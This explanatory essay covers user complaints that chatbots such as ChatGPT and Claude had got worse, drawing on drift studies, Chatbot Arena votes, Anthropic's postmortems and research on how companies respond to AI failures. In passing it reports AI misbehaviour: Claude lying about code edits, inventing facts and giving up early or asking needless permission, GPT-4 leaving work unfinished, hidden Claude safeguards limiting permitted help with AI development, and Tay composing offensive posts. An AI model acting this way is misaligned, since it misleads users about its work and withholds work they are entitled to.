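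Random variation does not account for differences this large. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, and 2.8 percent of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. From the March version to the June version, 27 percent of the model's opinions changed.

Still, the study tested labeled snapshots rather than the ChatGPT app that many complaints were about, and some complaints predated the June version. *ChatLog* (2023) partly addresses this by tracking ChatGPT over several months. Scores shifted noticeably between March and April and again between June and July but were steady in between, a pattern that suggests new versions. In April, ChatGPT got worse at answering questions about a passage of text, and in July it got better at identifying emotions.

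Neither study contains evidence that OpenAI weakened the model to save money, and Matei Zaharia confirmed to critics that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it. They also did not claim an overall decline. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou said it was "very difficult to say" whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

OpenAI's tone changed after the study. On July 19 Logan Kilpatrick, its head of developer relations, wrote that the team was aware of the reported regressions and looking into them. OpenAI also kept the March snapshots available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned, and conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as The Decoder reported. This concession was much closer to what Chen, Zaharia and Zou had measured than OpenAI's earlier claim that "we make each new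 version smarter".

By then, many users had taken Welinder's denial as gaslighting, according to AI as Normal Technology. The label seems only partly fair, since he had asked for counterexamples and accepted one. But he had also attributed the problem to users rather than the product, without showing what had changed in the product. Willison (2023) thought the complaints were more likely due to fading novelty, but still called the lack of release notes perhaps "the biggest story here".

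### The "lazy" GPT-4, and two separate questions

Complaints returned in late 2023, when users said that GPT-4 had become lazy and that they were getting outlines instead of finished code, or instructions to fill in the rest themselves. In December OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on social media. It said it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness was not intentional, and that it was working on a fix. In January 2024 it released a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce the problem.

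If OpenAI's reply was accurate, the company did not secretly change the model in late November or December. The November 11 update or something in the product layer could still have caused the laziness. OpenAI did not explain why the model was leaving work unfinished when nobody had intended it to.

"They secretly made it dumber to save money" combines four claims: the answers are different, they are worse, the company caused this, and it did so on purpose to cut costs. Users have direct evidence only for the first two, and only from their own work. The company has evidence about the other two. A user can therefore be right that something changed but wrong about why, and a company can refute the user's explanation without accounting for the change. In both 2023 disputes, OpenAI first answered the accusation about its conduct, which it could deny most easily.

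Welinder raised another possibility, that the product is the same and the user has changed. For three years nobody had good evidence either way.

### Over a million votes on models that did not change

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this possibility with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The visitor learns which models they were only after voting.

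Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only votes on pairs in which both models stay fixed. The fixed models were 33 dated snapshots from vendors and 73 open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights as a single file. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different versions over time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

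They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Let *q*(A) and *q*(B) be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let *r* be the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(*q*(A), *q*(B)) < *r*

and otherwise, unless the vote is a tie, picks the better answer. Suppose the answers deserve a 6 and a 5 and the voter's threshold is 5.5. Answer A wins. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same two answers get "both are bad", even though the voter still thinks A is better. The same thing happens if the threshold stays at 5.5 but the voter looks more closely, finds an extra mistake in each answer and marks them down to a 5 and a 4. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both as changes in the judge.

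The remaining possibility is that the answers got worse. The study's design makes this unlikely, because the models are fixed and voters do not know which ones they are judging. The analysis also compares each pair of models only with itself at other times, so the arrival of better models on the site does not affect the result.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall level of 17.1 percent. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. Across those pairs, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

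Voters' preferences between the models hardly moved. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time. In 2024 that share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share would have drifted toward half if voters had become careless, and it would also have fallen if only the stronger model had got worse.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then looked for other causes. In each of these tests the rise remained:

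| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People ask harder questions | Easy English prompts without follow-up | 1.30 |
| Vendors secretly alter snapshots | Pairs of open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| The website changed | Votes between changes to the page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different people vote | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Voters see different models | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

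Verdicts on open-weight models became harsher even faster than the average. This counts most against the theory that vendors shrink models to save money, because no vendor can quietly shrink a model whose weights are already public, though whoever runs it could still change its settings.

Welinder's hypothesis that heavy use reveals flaws fits this study fairly well, but it is incomplete. People who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to choose "both are bad" than less experienced voters in the same month. But newcomers also became harsher over time, and their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They may have used other chatbots before. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people judge a model against all the AI they have experienced, so a model that doesn't change seems to get worse. Seeing one strong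 model did not make a voter's next vote harsher, which suggests that this standard changes slowly.

The result is strong for Arena, but there are several reasons not to apply it to every complaint:

- The votes end in August 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code were available. Standards may have risen faster or slower since.
- Arena's visitors like to compare models, and they are not typical users. The "same voter" is really the same network address, which several people can share.
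- The public log has no prompts or answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not check verdicts on identical text. They could control only for features such as language and difficulty.
- Voters cast 92 percent of the votes in 2024, and most pairs did not stay on the site for long. Among the few pairs with votes over at least six months, the rise was a smaller 1.10 points a month. The stronger model's share of wins also fell in 2023, when votes were few, so the stable ranking is well established only from December of that year.
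- The average quality of the models rose almost exactly in step with the calendar. The data can't show that better AI caused the harsher verdicts and not something else that grew over the same months.

By design, the study excludes products that changed. It shows that complaints can rise without any change in the model, but it can't show that this happened with GPT-4 in 2023 or with any other product.

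### What happens when the model does change

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers the opposite situation, in which a company openly releases a new model. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to identify each post's topic, the AI system it mentioned, and whether its tone was positive or negative, then compared posts from before and after each release.

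GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, drew the worst reaction of any OpenAI release in the study. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and complaints about declining performance, inconsistent behavior and forced upgrades became much more common. Some users mourned GPT-4o as a companion, while others reported that their ways of writing or coding with it no longer worked. The model had clearly changed, but these posts can't show whether GPT-5 was worse, since a more capable model can still break a routine built around the old one. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because the angriest complaints faded.

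The negative share of Reddit posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025. Part of this increase came in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a period that largely overlaps with the Arena data. Rising standards could explain some of the increase, but they can't fully explain the Reddit trends, because the negative share of posts about Anthropic fell from 49 percent in late 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025. Either Anthropic's products improved faster than its users' standards rose, or a different mix of people was posting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not follow individual users, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Reddit users are also more technical than most, and the software that classified the tone of posts made some mistakes.

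### Telling a changed model from a changed judge

The Arena results suggest two rough tests for a wave of complaints, one of which is how fast it grows. A rise of 1.9 points a month, the rate for 2024, is less than half a point a week, so a gradual change in standards is a poor explanation for complaints that double in a few days. A sudden change in who is complaining could explain them. On August 7, 2024, Arena's traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped at the same time.

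The other test is whether similar products draw the same complaints. Of the 18 fixed models with the most votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so each would have appeared to be getting worse if examined alone. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the trend measured on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If complaints about one product grow while users of its rivals are no less satisfied than before, the product is the more likely cause.

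A company can check whether a model has changed much better than its users can. It can keep an old snapshot running and have people rate its answers blind alongside those of the current product. If both scores fall over time, standards have probably risen. If only the current product's score falls, the users have noticed a real decline, as Claude Code's users had in 2026 before Anthropic confirmed its engineering missteps. This comparison would still miss a fault that affects only some users or only long conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of long conversations in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed within two months while the model's name stayed the same.

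## How did Anthropic handle complaints that Claude had got worse?

Users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse in August 2024, in August and September 2025, and in spring 2026. The first time, Anthropic's Alex Albert replied in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem. Albert also said the company had not changed the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the systems that ran it. The other two times, something had gone wrong, and Anthropic published a postmortem six weeks after the first fault appeared in 2025 and seven weeks after in 2026.

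### August and September 2025: three faults in the servers

The 2025 faults were all in inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), and each kind needs its own software. The details below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page.

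| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Output corruption | Misconfigured TPU servers favored tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | None |
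| Compiler | A fault in the software that prepares the model for TPUs upset the selection of the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, August 26 to September 5; also Opus 3 | None |

The routing bug affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users were affected, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's record. Anthropic explained in its postmortem that these users each had at least one message misrouted, and that routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. As a result, the bug affected some users much more than others.

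Anthropic's public account came in stages:

- August 5: The routing bug begins. Complaints about Claude's programming become common only in late August.
- August 29: Anthropic announces that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers between August 25 and 28 because of a change to its inference software, which it has withdrawn. On the same day, a routine change to the way it divides requests among servers makes the routing bug much worse.
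- September 9: Anthropic announces that it has fixed two more bugs, one of which affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for a month. It is still looking into Opus 4.1.
- September 12: Anthropic says it has found the causes, sees no ongoing problems and will publish a postmortem.
- September 17: It publishes the postmortem.

The August 29 notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), was prompt but incomplete. It mentioned only the two Opus models, but the dates suggest that it described the output corruption bug, which went on affecting Sonnet 4 for four more days. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) put the length of the Opus failure at 56.5 hours.

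Many users never saw that notice or didn't connect it with the problems they were having. On September 9 a paying customer complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that communication had "dropped to zero" until users publicly shamed the company. That isn't quite accurate, but the status page had nothing about Sonnet 4 in late August. The customer also demanded routing percentages and exact rollout times, and the postmortem provided some of both eight days later.

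### Why nobody at Anthropic saw it sooner

Users described different problems and suspected different causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quoted a user whose Claude had "ignored its own plan", while others caught it lying about changes it had made to their code. Some users suspected throttling. Others blamed the complainers' larger projects or overlong conversations. In *Ask HN*, a discussion from the same month on the programmers' site Hacker News, one participant wondered whether Claude had simply "lost the wow factor". This is similar to the rising standards that researchers later measured on Chatbot Arena.

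Anthropic's tests also missed the bugs, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025). An agent that writes a faulty line, sees the error message and fixes the line still passes a test that scores only the finished program, even though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

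Privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting Anthropic's engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Even when many users complained on Reddit, the engineers could have almost no transcripts to study. The rules are a good reason for slow diagnosis, and few users would want them abolished, but they do not explain why the company waited to tell users that it was investigating.

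An invented example shows how easily a real bug can go unnoticed in the complaint figures. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 0.2 percent of them lead to a complaint, which makes 2,000 complaints on an average day. The count varies with the day of the week, new releases and social media trends, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings) of 200. The company investigates when the count passes 2,400, two standard deviations above average.

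Now a bug triples the complaint rate, to 0.6 percent, in the conversations it touches. If it touches a share *s* of all conversations, the extra complaints are

1,000,000 × *s* × (0.006 − 0.002) = 4,000 × *s*

These are the results if the swings follow a normal distribution:

| Share of conversations affected (invented) | Extra complaints a day | Average total | Chance of passing 2,400 on a given day |
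|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 40 | 2,040 | 4% |
| 5% | 200 | 2,200 | 16% |
| 16% | 640 | 2,640 | 88% |

If the bug affects 1 percent of conversations, it spoils 10,000 a day but barely changes the total number of complaints. Averaging over many days would help, but it would take 100 days for those 40 extra complaints to be two standard deviations above normal, even if each day's variation were independent of the last.

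The fault is much easier to see in the same complaints if the company records which servers handled each conversation. The faulty servers would normally produce 20 complaints a day and now produce 60, an increase too large to mistake for chance. But the company has to know in advance to sort complaints by server, and complaints on social media do not include that information.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. InfoQ reported that the software engineer Mike Hearn had objected on Hacker News that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, so a person would have to notice any errors.

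### March and April 2026: three changes to the product

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code. This time Anthropic identified three causes, all in the product layer, and each began as a deliberate change. The dates of the changes and fixes come from Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

- March 4: Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Complaints follow soon afterward, and it begins investigating them in early March.
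- March 26: It releases a change to the handling of idle sessions that contains a bug.
- April 2: Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, files a long complaint on GitHub.
- About April 6: Boris Cherny answers it, and Anthropic closes the issue as completed.
- April 7: Anthropic reverses the effort change.
- April 10: It fixes the bug in idle sessions.
- April 16: It releases Claude Opus 4.7, along with a new instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages.
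- April 20: It removes that instruction.
- April 23: It publishes the postmortem and resets all subscribers' usage limits.

Anthropic changed the effort setting from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

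The postmortem simplifies the reversal. VentureBeat (2026) reported that, according to Claude Code's changelog (its public list of updates), Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 for business plans and for customers who pay by use. The changelog did not list individual subscribers among them. They had high effort by April 23, but Anthropic gave no separate date for them.

The March 26 bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the reasons for past edits stay in the conversation. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next message cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Cherny gave the example of someone who returns to a 900,000-token session and uses up a significant part of their allowance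 with the next message.

Anthropic meant to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The constant deletions also stopped the cache from working, so users probably reached their usage limits faster. Complaints about forgetfulness and about usage limits, which had seemed unrelated, may therefore have had the same cause.

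The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Opus 4.7 later identified the bug when Anthropic gave it the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

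The length instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic tried removing individual lines of the hidden instructions and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Laurenzo's logs and Cherny's reply

Claude Code saves session transcripts on the user's computer, so Laurenzo could check her impression against months of records. Her complaint drew on 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a command) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

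Claw Times, citing The Register, reported that the average number of files Claude read before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Laurenzo's team also ran a script to detect when Claude tried to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission. The script found no cases before March 8, then about ten a day until the end of the month. Laurenzo concluded that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering". She also estimated that its reasoning had become about 67 percent shorter by late February.

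The analysis had the odd weakness that Claude itself wrote the attached report, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* pointed out. Cherny, who writes on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for her care but thought Claude had misread the logs. Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the screen to save time, and the saved transcripts no longer contained it, so a program searching them for reasoning could easily give the false result that the model had stopped reasoning.

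This is a serious objection to the 67 percent figure. It doesn't apply to the file reads or the attempts to stop early, which are visible even when the reasoning is hidden.

Cherny attributed any real difference to two other changes. "Adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, and the medium effort default began, he said, on March 3. He recommended a higher effort setting, but *The Claude Code Nerf* recounts that Laurenzo's team was already using the maximum, so this could not have solved her problem. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also found Claude "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort.

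A few hours later, another user sent Cherny the identifiers of several bad sessions, and he read five transcripts. Writing again as bcherny, he confirmed that these sessions had run at high effort throughout. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny said that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

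The user tried this and still got poor results, but another user reported a huge improvement. Readers asked why the GitHub issue was still closed if Anthropic was now looking into a fault. One reader defended Cherny, saying new data had arrived between the two replies. Someone who read only the GitHub page would have learned much less than someone who followed the Hacker News comments.

### What the postmortem confirmed

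Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame. This supports Laurenzo's general claim that Claude Code had got worse, though the support for her particular findings is patchier.

The bug in idle sessions fits the last week of her March data well. It would have affected people at every effort setting, and a model that has lost its reasoning might make careless edits or give up early. The lower default could explain some of the problems she reported in early March, but only if her team had not yet switched to maximum effort. The length instruction can't explain any of them, because Anthropic introduced it two weeks after she complained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that her reported symptoms "align closely"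 with all three causes, which overstates the match.

The earliest cause Anthropic identified dates from March 4, so its account does not support the claim that Claude began getting worse in February. It also does not support the theory of a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report attached to Laurenzo's complaint. Noxa wrote that Anthropic was varying the depth of reasoning with server load and had hidden the reasoning "so no one could notice". Noxa's logs could reveal changes in Claude's behavior but not Anthropic's motive. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

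Adaptive thinking is the most important point still in dispute. It began in February, when Laurenzo said the trouble started, and Cherny had seen it fail in real sessions. The postmortem does not mention it. Anthropic may have found that the fault was rare, or may have treated it as a matter for the model team. Without an explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude got worse in February or, if it did, how much adaptive thinking contributed.

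Some users also questioned whether the trouble was confined to Claude Code. Anthropic said that its API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude, was unaffected. But on Hacker News, people who used Claude through GitHub Copilot and an independent tool called pi described a similar decline. Those are only anecdotes, and some of the complaints may have come from people whose expectations had risen, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggested at the time.

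The most widely shared numerical evidence was weaker than Laurenzo's. On April 12 the testing group BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its accuracy benchmark. According to VentureBeat, the outside researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the first test had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the tasks that appeared in both tests, the score had dropped by only about two points, mostly because of a single invented answer.

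### Were users "gaslit"?

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's answers than about the faults. Nolan wrote that the company had at first implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at the medical AI company Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team, among others, of gaslighting anyone who raised concerns, and said this made people question "the quality of your own work".

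Cherny replied "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. He pointed out that the company had announced the effort change in the changelog and in a message that appeared when users opened the program. In April Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the technical causes "in full", and it repeated in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models.

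The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it announced the effort change. Anthropic's staff and the postmortem contradict the statement in *The Claude Code Nerf* that the change appeared in no release notes. Some affected users still missed the announcement. One told Cherny that he had learned of the new default only when the quality "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day of work.

The announcement also addressed only one of the three problems. A company can't list a bug in its changelog before it knows the bug exists. When Cherny advised people in early April to raise the effort setting, the idle-session bug had been running for more than a week, and raising the setting would not have fixed it. There is no sign that he knew this, but his advice implied to users with the bug that they could fix the problem by changing their own settings.

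Anthropic's conduct after April 10 is harder to defend, because by then it had found and fixed a bug that made Claude forget its own reasoning. On April 11 Shihipar said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about declining quality, though he may have meant only the claims of deliberate sabotage. Three days later Nolan reported that Anthropic would not answer specific questions about the complaints on the record. Anthropic did not explain the bug until April 23. A company may reasonably want to finish an investigation before describing it, but Anthropic could have confirmed the bug in a sentence.

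Anthropic's statement that it never degrades its models is probably true in the sense the company intended, but it is easy to misunderstand. The model's weights did not change, but Anthropic knowingly accepted "slightly lower intelligence" in return for speed in the product, which is what customers pay for. Calling the whole response gaslighting goes too far, since Cherny read users' transcripts and publicly revised his explanation. The early replies are more fairly described as minimization, because they admitted that settings had changed but presented the consequences as a matter of preference.

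Suspicion about money also continued after the postmortem. On March 26, the day it released the faulty change, Anthropic announced that session limits would run out faster at busy hours because of growing demand. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo's March usage would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's pay-per-use rates, but her subscriptions cost $400. Anthropic admitted to Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. In May, Orosz (2026) asked in *The Pulse* whether a capacity shortage explained Anthropic's treatment of developers. A shortage would give Anthropic a motive to reduce reasoning, but also an innocent reason to make the program faster and cheaper to use.

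### Disclosures, omissions and promises

Both postmortems give much more detail than a typical apology, including dates, the models affected, how the problems arose and why tests missed them. In April 2026 Anthropic also published the wording of the harmful instruction, so outsiders could test it. It credited the people who had used `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples.

The largest gap in both documents is the extent of the damage. In 2025 Anthropic published the shares affected only for the routing bug, and did not disclose how many of the affected 30 percent had one bad message and how many had hundreds. In 2026 it published no share of users or sessions for any of the three problems. The only measured loss of quality it reported was the 3 percent drop from the change that lasted four days. Nolan reported that the security company TrustedSec had measured a 47 percent fall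 in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures come from different tests, and Anthropic published no figure for March that could resolve the difference.

The 2026 postmortem also leaves out other changes from the same period. On March 6, Anthropic changed how long Claude Code keeps text in its cache, which a user blamed for higher costs. Anthropic engineer Jarred Sumner confirmed the change but denied that it made the product worse. The postmortem also does not address a complaint, noted by InfoQ, that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and shows this only in detailed logs. Someone watching the screen may notice a poor result, but an automated system can build several more steps on it.

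It is hard to tell whether Anthropic kept its 2025 promises. Its tests did not initially reproduce the 2026 problems, so any improvements it made were not enough for Claude Code. They may still have worked for their original purpose, since better checks on servers would not necessarily reveal a bad default or a bug in a program on the user's computer. Anthropic also told The Decoder in September 2025 that it was working to improve its communication with developers, but its silence in April 2026 suggests limited progress.

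In 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run broad tests on each model before changing the hidden instructions, to gradually release any changes that might reduce Claude's intelligence, and to improve its automated code review. These are sensible responses to the particular failures, but they happen inside the company, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic carried them out.

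After April 20, a user found that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief, such as "short and concise". These were separate from the limit that Anthropic said it had removed, and Anthropic had not promised to remove them. InfoQ nonetheless treated them as evidence that the limit was still in place.

Anthropic's most visible promise was a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. The account was posting by April 24, as kocpc showed. Less than two months later, Anthropic faced criticism for invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and said it would make the safeguards visible.

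## What do companies say once a report is public?

Anthropic published long postmortems about Claude, but companies respond to most alarming outputs much more briefly. A spokesperson sends a reporter a few sentences that name a cause and promise a fix, and the company often adds nothing later. The causes companies name are similar enough to compare with the information that later became public.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

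Public relations researchers studied such statements long before chatbots existed. One of their main frameworks is Situational Crisis Communication Theory, developed by W. Timothy Coombs, a professor of communication. It starts from the observation that people look for someone to blame when something bad and unexpected happens. The more they blame an organization, the more its reputation suffers, so the best response depends on how much blame it faces. Coombs divides the main responses into three groups:

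- **Deny.** The organization claims that there is no crisis or that it had no part in it. It may also attack the accuser or blame someone else.
- **Diminish.** It accepts that something happened but offers an excuse ("we didn't intend this") or a justification ("the harm was small"). Minimization belongs here.
- **Rebuild.** It apologizes or compensates the people it harmed.

People assign little blame to an organization that looks like a victim, for example of a false rumor or product tampering. They assign somewhat more for a technical fault, and the most for misconduct or preventable human error. A history of similar incidents increases the blame in every case. Under the theory, an organization should deny false rumors, offer excuses for accidents, and apologize or offer compensation when the public holds it responsible.

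This gives companies a reason to care about how people classify a failure. If people attribute a chatbot's insults to malicious users, the company looks like a victim of tampering, whereas attributing them to a bug makes them look like an accident.

Coombs's *State of Crisis Communication* summarizes experiments in which organizations suffered less damage when they disclosed a crisis before anyone else did. Denial protects a reputation if people believe it, but makes the damage worse if the organization turns out to be even slightly responsible. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) tested this with a case of management misconduct. People were angrier at an organization that had denied responsibility before it was found guilty. After a guilty finding, denial and silence both protected its reputation significantly less than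 positive action did.

Those results depend on the organization in the experiment being found guilty. Outsiders can rarely establish why a chatbot gave a particular reply, because the company holds the logs and the history of changes. A company that offers a convenient explanation therefore runs less risk than that organization did. The theory is also about what protects a reputation, and a false excuse can protect one well.

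### Three studies of company responses

The largest count is in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,705 entries from three incident databases, using one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses reported in each article and found some in about 6,900 of them. It then gave each of those articles up to five labels from a list called the AI Risk Response Taxonomy. "Avoidance and denial" accounted for 288 of the 23,994 labels, or 1.2 percent, and appeared in about 4 percent of the labeled articles.

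Popchanovska and colleagues think the figure for how often companies deny or avoid responsibility is probably too low, because silence and delay seldom lead to an article. Their definition also excludes companies that dispute technical claims while still fixing the problem, so a company that blamed users and improved a filter on the same day would normally not be counted.

The labels are imperfect too. GPT-5-mini received the labels' names without their definitions, and it classified an executive's reply to a protester ("I heard your protest, thank you") as denial. In a check of 100 articles, about 87 percent of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution, which can be the most important part of a company's statement. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that the taxonomy records what articles reported, not whether a company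 did what it announced or whether the action worked.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, one of the same databases. They developed their categories by reading 200 cases closely, then had GPT-4 Turbo apply them to the whole set. In 541 incidents, or 51 percent, the party responsible for the harm made a public statement. Six percent of incidents involved compensation, and 4 percent involved the permanent withdrawal of a product or feature. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents but changed the design of a system in only 109.

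Part of that gap may come from the sources, since a news article is more likely to quote a spokesperson than to describe an engineer's fix two months later. The 541 statements include apologies, justifications and denials. Xiao and colleagues did not count these separately, so their study shows that companies often comment but not how often they admit fault.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a stricter test. Editors of the AI Incident Database, another of the three collections, are supposed to mark official responses from the organizations that built or ran a system. Of 962 incidents, 48 had at least one marked report. The researchers read the marked reports and found that 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, schools or lawmakers, and others contained a quote that a journalist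 or regulator had requested.

Only five reports were official statements that the organization had volunteered. They included Microsoft's post about its chatbot Tay, a security company's report on a robot that hit a toddler in a shopping center, and Google's statement on historically inaccurate pictures from its chatbot Gemini. These failures were so public that the organizations could hardly deny them. Richards and colleagues found that the organizations said they intended to learn from the failures but said nothing about what they had learned.

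In 29 percent of the 48 incidents marked as having a response, nobody knew who had built or run the system, compared with 9 percent of the whole database. Most such incidents involve deepfakes, and the "response" came from people the deepfakes had affected or alarmed. Incidents in which one company both built and ran the system, as with most chatbots, made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of those with a response. Tentative evidence also suggests that companies do more for organizations than for individuals. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organization, but responded to the Tay affair with a blog post.

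Companies usually answer journalists who ask but seldom publish their own account, so the 51 percent that Xiao and colleagues found is compatible with the five reports that Richards and colleagues found. These answers often blame someone else. When hospitals found that a sepsis-prediction program made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

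Companies can also blame the AI. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and saw companies beginning to take advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. In an extreme later case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, according to the records that Popchanovska and colleagues traced.

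### "Users provoked it": Tay and Copilot

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline and told Digital Trends that there had been "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in a longer post (copied in the AI Incident Database) that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability".

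Much of this was true, since Tay had a "repeat after me" feature that let anyone dictate a slur and have the chatbot post it. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) noted that some of the offensive replies were "organic", meaning Tay had composed them itself. Microsoft never disclosed the exact vulnerability, so outsiders could not tell how many of the worst posts resulted from it.

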